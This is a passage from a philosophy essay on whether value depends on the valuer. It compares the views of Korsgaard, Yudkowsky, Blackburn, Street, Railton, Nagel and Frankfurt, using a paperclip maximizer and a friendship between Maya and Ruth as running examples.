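She still has a use for "just plain good". When people decide what to do, they ask which ends are worth pursuing, and they call those ends good. Some things that are good for someone, such as the assassin's steely heart, don't pass this test.

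On this view, the maximizer is right if it thinks friendship isn't good for it. It may be less like a tortoise than an air conditioner, which is "better off" with a clean filter only figuratively. If so, nothing is good for the maximizer, not even paperclips. Maya and Ruth are alive, and their friendship is good for both of them. Whether the maximizer ought to take this into account doesn't depend on whether friendship is good for the maximizer.

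On Korsgaard's view, Moore's beautiful world, which nobody will ever see, isn't good, because it is good for nobody. Many people will accept that. Her view is harder to accept when applied to two worlds with entirely different inhabitants, one prosperous and free, the other poor and violent. Nobody exists in both, so the happy world isn't better for any individual, and Korsgaard concludes that we can't simply compare the two. She says instead that the happy world is better because a creator would owe it to whoever gets created to make that world. This explanation seems backwards to anyone who thinks that the creator ought to make the happy world *because* it is better.

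Korsgaard also denies that we can add up what is good for different people. Suppose Adam and Bella each have 6 units of happiness, and moving some chocolate from Adam to Bella would leave him with 5 and her with 9. The total rises from 12 to 14, but no one person has both Adam's happiness and Bella's, so the higher total is not better for anyone. A person can reject this conclusion and still agree with Korsgaard about carrots and friendship.

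### A fixed standard that only some minds care about

Maya may feel that this concedes too much, because she thinks friendship is good, not merely good for creatures like her. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky (2012) tries to preserve that view without supposing that every mind would agree. He argues that words such as "good" and "right" name a fixed standard, roughly as "six" names a number.

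Yudkowsky imagines three people who find a pie in unclaimed territory. One of them, Zaire, demands all of it. Equal shares are fair even though Zaire refuses to agree, because fairness isn't defined as whatever everyone accepts as fair. Fairness isn't a physical part of the pie either. But if one heap has 2 apples and another has 3, the product of those numbers is 6, even though the 6 isn't a physical object on the table. He thinks that when people judge something to be good, they are comparing the world with a standard in a similar way.

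Yudkowsky takes the standard to favor the things on a list by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes friendship, life, knowledge, beauty and freedom. Because the standard is fixed, changing people wouldn't change what is good. Yudkowsky compares this to his own sense of elegance in mathematics. If someone rewired his brain so that he got a similar thrill from proofs containing lots of vowels, those proofs would not become elegant, and he would just be responding to something other than elegance.

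Yudkowsky differs from Street on this point. If surgeons turned Maya into a paperclip maximizer, Street would say that paperclips had become valuable for her, whereas Yudkowsky would say that friendship was still good and that Maya had stopped caring about what is good.

On his view, the maximizer isn't mistaken about friendship, because it isn't trying to work out what is good. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), he explains that two people disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them could be wrong about it. A paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer act differently, but they aren't giving different answers to the same question.

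The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that this gets human disagreement wrong. If Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't, they contradict each other, but on Yudkowsky's account Bob seems to be making a claim about his own standard, which Sally need not dispute. Yudkowsky answers that people can't easily see what their own standard implies. The standard is like a short computer program whose output nobody has yet seen. Bob may have false beliefs about fetuses, or his upbringing may influence him in ways he would reject. Sally can point this out if her standard is close enough to his. Yudkowsky thinks human standards are usually close enough, and he warns against treating people whose arguments we dislike like paperclip maximizers. Even a psychopath might share our standard if, with full information, he would choose to take a pill that cured him.

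How much humans' standards of value overlap is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky may overestimate the overlap. If Bob's and Sally's standards differ on the point in question, they only seem to disagree.

Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, makes a different criticism. Yudkowsky says that moral judgment is "logic all the way down", but logic needs starting points, and Pigliucci thinks that neither logic nor physics can show that life is better than paperclips. He thinks the starting points come from the biology of conscious social animals. Yudkowsky can accept much of this. Biology may explain why human beings care about their moral standard, just as it may explain why they learned to count, without being part of what the standard implies. But Pigliucci is right that logic doesn't determine which standard to use, and the maximizer has its own, by which friendship rates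 poorly.

### Moral truth without moral facts

The philosopher Simon Blackburn also wants Maya to be able to say that friendship is good without adding "for us". He starts from the idea that people who call something good are expressing an attitude, such as approval, rather than describing a fact. He then tries to show that they can still say nearly everything a realist says, a project he calls quasi-realism.

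Blackburn interprets each of the realist's sentences as expressing an attitude. "It is true that friendship is good" expresses the same approval as "Friendship is good". "I might be wrong about that" expresses the speaker's recognition that a better-informed or more sensitive outlook might not include this approval. The hardest case is a claim such as "Kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone approved of it", which seems to require a fact that doesn't depend on attitudes. Blackburn treats this claim as another moral judgment. When we imagine a world where everyone approves of kicking dogs, we still disapprove of the kicking there, because we object to the dog's pain and not to our own disapproval of it.

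Maya can therefore say that friendship is good whatever the maximizer wants, and that the maximizer is wrong if it denies this. She makes this judgment from her own standpoint, but it is about friendship, not her standpoint. If the maximizer makes no value judgments, she can't accuse it of a false one, though she can still deplore its indifference.

Peter Geach raised a problem for theories that start from attitudes. Someone can say "If kicking dogs is wrong, then kicking cats is wrong" without disapproving of anything. Blackburn suggested that such a sentence expresses a commitment to combining one's attitudes in a certain way. Someone who accepts the sentence and disapproves of kicking dogs, but is content to kick cats, has attitudes that clash. Critics reply that this person seems to be making a logical mistake, which is more than a clash of attitudes.

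Andy Egan found another difficulty in 2007. If being wrong means holding an attitude that one would give up as one's outlook improved, then Maya can think that other people's deepest attitudes are wrong even if those attitudes would survive every improvement those people would recognize, but she can't think this about her own. Blackburn can try to loosen the link between error and improvement, but then it becomes less clear what Maya is worried about when she wonders whether she is wrong, which a realist can easily explain.

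### Whether value becomes arbitrary

Maya has many reasons to care about Ruth, even if her values depend on her nature and the maximizer's on its design. Ruth is funny and kind, and she once drove through the night to help Maya. It may still seem arbitrary that Maya cares about Ruth and not about paperclips, because she has no reason that would move a mind that cares about none of these things.

Maya also can't make something valuable just by deciding that it is. Lonnie was wrong about milk, as Maya was about Sunday. These theories agree with Hume that people don't choose most of their deepest concerns.

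But the charge of arbitrariness can mean that neither standpoint is better than the other. Yudkowsky answers that by our standard, making paperclips is arbitrary and caring about friends isn't. That is true if he is right about our standard, but the maximizer can answer that the reverse is true by its own. He accepts this, and says that anyone who still asks whether friendship is *really* better must have some standard in mind when they say "really".

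A realist will find this unsatisfying, because the question was meant to be about which standard is correct. The others can reply that this question has no answer and that Maya doesn't need one. She went to the hospital because Ruth was ill, without first establishing that the value of friendship could be proved to someone who cared about nothing.

### Whether cruelty is good for a coherent sadist

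If value depends on the valuer, then torture may be valuable for a Caligula whose values are perfectly coherent. The theories differ in how far they imply this.

Yudkowsky and Blackburn can reject outright the claim that torture is good if the torturer values it. By Yudkowsky's fixed standard, torture is bad whatever Caligula cares about. Blackburn can condemn it in every imagined case, including one in which everybody enjoys watching. Korsgaard can say that something good for a torturer isn't necessarily worth promoting.

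Railton may have to allow that cruelty is in Caligula's interest, but he distinguishes what is good for a person from what is morally right. He holds that moral requirements can apply to people who have no reason to obey them. His example is Hume's sensible knave, who understands what justice is and agrees that his own attitude is unjust, yet asks, "But what is that to me?" Railton thinks the knave can ask this without misunderstanding anything, just as he can know who is wealthy without wanting wealth.

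Street is the least able to say that Caligula has reason to act differently, because her theory is about reasons in general. She suggests setting aside our intuitions about specifically *moral* reasons, which may differ from what a person has most reason to do overall. Caligula could then act immorally while doing what he has most reason to do, though Street isn't recommending that he do so.

That makes Street's conclusion less shocking, but it still counts against her view. She knowingly accepts this because she thinks realism has worse problems.

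### Learning that one's ends could have been different

Suppose Maya now accepts that she cares about Ruth only because she belongs to a social species and happened to sit next to Ruth at school. If her ancestors or her seat had been different, she would have cared about something else. Should knowing this make her care less about Ruth?

Thomas Nagel's essay "The Absurd" (1971) explains why someone might think so. People take their lives seriously, yet they can also step back and see everything they care about as open to doubt. Nagel thinks this clash makes life absurd but denies that it takes away people's reasons. Nobody needs a further justification for taking aspirin for a headache or stopping a child from touching a hot stove. The chain of reasons ends within a life, and stepping back doesn't change that.

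He also argues that a grander purpose would not help, since people could step back from that too and ask why it mattered. The same would be true of a goal that every possible mind shared. Maya could ask why she should care what all minds want, and she would have to answer from what she already cared about. Nagel does think stepping back changes people a little, and they return to their ordinary concerns with some irony.

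Harry Frankfurt says in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that love is not a response to independent worth. His children are so valuable to him because he loves them, and he doesn't love them because he noticed their value first. He describes love as concern for the beloved's own sake, so the value is still final rather than instrumental, even though it depends on the lover. A lover also can't stop loving at will, so Maya's love for Ruth isn't optional now, even though it could easily never have begun.

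Frankfurt's account fits parents better than friends. Maya would say that she loves Ruth partly for her kindness and humor, and she might stop loving her if Ruth became cruel. But she wouldn't exchange Ruth for a stranger who was slightly kinder and funnier. Her refusal would be strange if she loved only those qualities. Frankfurt can explain it, because on his account she loves Ruth herself.

Maya would also use the ends she has now to decide whether to care less. If someone offered her a pill that would replace her concern for Ruth with a concern for paperclips, she would, like Gandhi with his pill, judge the change a disaster, because Ruth would be left alone in hospital. She would count the contingency of her love as a reason to give it up only if she valued not having contingent ends. Few people value that for its own sake, and for those who do, it is another contingent end.

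Judging by one's present ends protects bad ends as well as good ones, so a bigot could use this reasoning to refuse a pill that would cure his hatred. But he has other values and beliefs, including that people shouldn't hate others because of lies. If he learns that he hates his neighbors only because his father lied to him about them, his hatred is wrong by his own standard. Yudkowsky's Bob is in a similar position when he discovers an influence on his views that he considers illegitimate.

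So a value's origin can be a reason to give it up, when the person's other values count against that origin. The mere fact that a person could have valued something else is different. It should worry Maya if she cared about Ruth only because she believed that friendship had value independent of all valuers, since Street's dilemma gives her reason to doubt that belief. But she cares because Ruth is her friend, and learning about the seating plan at school gives her no reason to doubt that.
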